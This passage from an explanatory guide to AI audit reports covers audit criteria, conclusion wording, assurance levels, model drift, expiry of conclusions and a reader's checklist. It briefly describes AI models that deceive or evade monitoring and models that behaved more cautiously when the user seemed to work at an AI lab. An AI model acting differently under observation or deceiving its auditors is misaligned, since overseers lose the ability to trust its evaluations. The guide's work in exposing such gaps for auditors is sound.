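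*Because the bank counted only errors that led to a successful complaint, its statement does not fairly present how often the assistant was wrong.*

Withdrawing would keep the auditor's name off a misleading figure, but customers might never learn why the auditor left. If the bank has already advertised the 0.1%, an adverse report is more useful to customers, provided the bank publishes it. The auditor should therefore try to get the bank to agree at the outset to publish the report, whatever its conclusion.

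### Criteria written for a special purpose

Some criteria suit one group of users and mislead another. If a report for the bank's regulator covers whether the assistant reproduces the fee schedule, customers who read it could think it covers what the bank will charge.

When criteria serve a specific purpose, ISAE 3000 requires the report to say so and to warn that the results may not be suitable for another purpose. The auditor may also restrict who can receive or use the report. For the regulator's audit, the warning might read:

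*We used criteria designed for the bank's regulator, which wanted to know whether the assistant reproduces the fee schedule. The result may not be suitable for other purposes, such as estimating what a payment will cost.*

The warning doesn't make poor criteria acceptable. The IAASB considers criteria designed for a particular engagement unsuitable if they produce a result or a report that misleads the intended users. The warning also does little good if the bank advertises the headline result without it, so when deciding whether to accept the work, the auditor should ask how widely the bank is likely to distribute the result.

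### Three conclusions about one assistant

The first conclusion judges the bank's management system:

*In our opinion, from 1 July to 30 September 2026, the bank's system for managing its AI assistant complied, in all material respects, with ISO/IEC 42001:2023.*

A reader may infer that the bank had assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, carried out internal audits and set up a process for correcting problems. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the bank would deal with a faulty update. The reader can't use it to estimate how many answers were wrong, because the standard lets the bank decide how accurate the assistant should be.

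The second conclusion judges a measured error rate:

*The bank states that, from 1 July to 30 September 2026, no more than 1% of its assistant's answers to fee questions were wrong. In our opinion, this statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated. An answer was wrong if it did not give the amount in the fee schedule published that day, with the conditions that applied to the account or payment the customer described. We marked 2,000 answers, chosen at random, and found nine wrong. The assistant also declined 7% of fee questions, which we did not count as answers. We did not test any version that the bank introduced after 30 September.*

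Nine errors in 2,000 answers give an estimated error rate of 0.45% and a 95% upper bound of about 0.8%, which is within the bank's limit. A reader may infer that the assistant rarely misquoted the schedule during those three months, but not that the bank charged the quoted amounts, that the errors were small, or that every group of customers got equally good answers. If business customers asked a fifth of the fee questions and all nine errors were in answers to them, their error rate was more than 2%.

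The third conclusion overclaims:

*We have independently audited the bank's AI assistant and confirm that it is accurate, safe and fully compliant with leading standards.*

An auditor could write this with the same evidence as the second conclusion. It gives no criterion for "accurate", doesn't show that anyone tested whether the assistant was "safe", and doesn't name the "leading standards". The present tense turns a result about last quarter into a claim about today, and "confirm" suggests a certainty that no sample can provide. A reader can infer only that an auditor did some work. Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside an audit's scope.

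Vague wording can mislead even when it sounds modest. The IAASB objects to companies describing their information as "in substantial compliance" with a set of criteria, because readers can't tell which requirements the company missed. The phrase "substantially complied" in the Illinois law has the same weakness. Auditors can reduce the problem by listing every requirement the company failed to meet.

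Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who reports with a symbol must also make a written report readily available, for instance through a link. If the bank's app shows an "independently audited" badge, a customer should be able to tap it and read the second conclusion in full.

### AI Assurance Levels

A reader also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for frontier developers, each combining a depth of access with a degree of confidence in the audit's findings.

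| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor may still miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends weeks or a few months testing one system from outside, and relies heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff, and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
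| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Checks continuously for active deception, including by testing hardware and inspecting sites without notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

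Higher levels remove some errors of scope, because the auditor examines more of the company's systems, but they don't make the criteria more relevant. For example, the AI supplier gave its new model one attempt at each of 40 hacking tasks. An AAL-4 auditor with tamper-evident logs and several independent teams could establish almost beyond doubt that the model completed 14, but not how many it would complete with 20 attempts at each. An AAL-1 auditor who was free to set a better criterion could find that out within weeks.

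A report therefore needs to state the assurance level and the criteria separately. Reporting "AAL-3" without the criteria is like reporting "95% confidence" without stating the claim it refers to.

### When a conclusion lapses

A sound conclusion about July to September is still true in October, but it is weaker evidence about the assistant that customers are using by then. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor gives no conclusion about whether a process will keep working and has no duty to run further tests after the date of the report. But the auditor must respond appropriately if someone later discovers a fact that might have changed the report. If the bank finds in December that 5,000 of August's conversations were missing from the log, the auditor may have to amend the original conclusion.

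A company may not know when its AI system has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models from several providers whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. By September 2026, two of the four models tested a year earlier had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same name, including its version date. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. With identical prompts a year later, the gap was €12,966, and a joint test of nine measured biases showed a significant change.

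When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite bias was almost unchanged, which suggests that the difference over the year was more than ordinary variation. But the first round did not record which model answered, so the cause of that difference is uncertain. The provider may have changed its filters, default settings or infrastructure. Providers also sometimes replace the model behind a name outright. From October 2026, for example, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

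A successor can also show the same bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the others it funded. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

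Because every model favoured elite founders in the main test, Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models instead of single ones. A class-wide audit could tell an auditor which biases to look for, but the size of those biases varied too much for its result to support a pass mark for any one model. Facchini also recommends recording the model version with every response, which is more immediately useful to the bank. Providers promised at most six months' notice of changes, and they missed both of the notice periods that Facchini could check. New York City's yearly bias audits can therefore easily outlast the models they describe.

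### Giving a conclusion an expiry date

Most AI governance documents have no expiry date, so readers may treat them as permanently valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes that such documents state which events end their validity, how long they stay valid otherwise, and who must start the new check. Its model is aviation, where a company that changes a certified tool has to show that the change doesn't matter. The same rule would suit the bank, which knows more about its updates than the auditor does.

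For the second conclusion, the statement could be:

*Do not rely on this result as evidence about the current assistant after 31 December 2026, or after any earlier change to its model, its instructions or the way it reads the fee schedule. The bank's head of digital services must report such changes to the auditor within five working days.*

If every small edit invalidated the conclusion, the bank would constantly be paying for audits. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording the exact set-up behind each piece of evidence and the components it depends on. Changing a component would then affect only the evidence that depends on that component. A new colour for the chat window would have no effect, a reworded greeting might need a quick review, and a new method of reading the schedule would require a new test. Srivastava has not tested whether this leads to better decisions.

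Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lose their status automatically after a material change, but note that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. Until there is, a fixed retesting cycle, such as the quarterly one in AIUC-1, is a sensible way to catch unreported changes.

### Testing again or choosing again

A change can make either the evidence or the criteria out of date. If the auditor renews the conclusion only by repeating the old test, any problem with the criteria will remain.

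| Change | Test again? | Choose criteria again? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Yes | Only if it brings abilities that the criteria don't cover, such as refunding a fee |
| The bank lets the assistant answer mortgage questions | Yes | Yes, because the current fee schedule covers only personal and business accounts |
| An answer causes a customer serious harm | Yes, for that type of question | Yes, if the answer was correct under the current criteria |
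| A standards body revises a standard that the criteria cite | Yes, for requirements that have changed | Yes, after comparing the two editions |
| A year passes without any of these | Yes | Review them, because small changes in fees and customers add up |

As an example of the incident in the third row, suppose a customer asks whether the bank charges for closing an account. The assistant correctly says no, but doesn't mention that any remaining overdraft becomes due immediately, and the customer ends up £200 out of pocket. Marking another 2,000 answers won't reveal this problem, because the answer matches the fee schedule. The bank has to decide whether a correct answer should also mention serious consequences of the action the customer is considering.

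A revised standard doesn't invalidate an old report, as long as the report names the edition the audit used. But if the new edition adds a requirement because of a newly discovered danger, a buyer should ask about that danger without waiting for the old certificate to expire.

### Keeping results comparable

New criteria can make a steady system appear to improve or decline. Suppose the bank adopts a stricter rule next year, and the auditor finds 24 errors in 2,000 answers instead of nine. The auditor should also mark the new sample under the old rule. If ten answers fail under the old rule, the assistant has hardly changed, and the stricter rule accounts for the other 14 errors. If the bank still has last year's answers, the auditor can also mark those under the new rule to have two years of results to compare.

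To compare two versions of the assistant, the bank needs a fixed set of questions with the same wording, settings and marking rules. Facchini saved every prompt and checked that the files from both years were identical, which ruled out a change in the questions. The bank should run its set on the old version before the supplier retires it, because it may not be able to later.

Reusing a fixed set of test conversations shows whether the assistant has changed, but the set grows less like real use as customers ask about new things. The auditor should therefore use it only for comparisons and estimate the error rate from fresh conversations. The auditor should also keep the set private. Under ISAE 3000, it may also be relevant to disclose in the report any change in how the auditor or the company measured the result.

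### Questions for any AI audit report

Even a recent report can mislead if the system behaved differently during the test than it does in ordinary use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't appear to be under observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Claims about what a new model might do therefore need deliberate tests as well.

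Readers should also look for what a company removed. Krywko reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting outside evaluators publish their findings, while the company keeps the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei says the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Readers still need to see the criteria and the pass marks, even if a company removes other information.

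Before relying on any AI audit report, a reader should ask:

1. What did the auditor examine, in which version and over which dates?
2. What counted as a pass, and could someone outside the company apply that rule to an example?
3. Who chose the criteria and the pass mark, and did they do so before seeing any results?
4. Which decision can the result inform, and what could still go wrong for someone who relies on it?
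5. What did the auditor test directly, and what did the auditor accept on the company's word?
6. How many cases did the auditor check, and how did they choose them?
7. Did the test resemble ordinary use, and could the system have detected that it was a test?
8. What did the auditor or the company exclude or redact, and why?
9. Is the conclusion qualified or adverse, and does the company's publicity reflect that?
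10. Who paid the auditor, and did the auditor help design what they later judged?
11. What has changed since the audit, and who has to report such changes?
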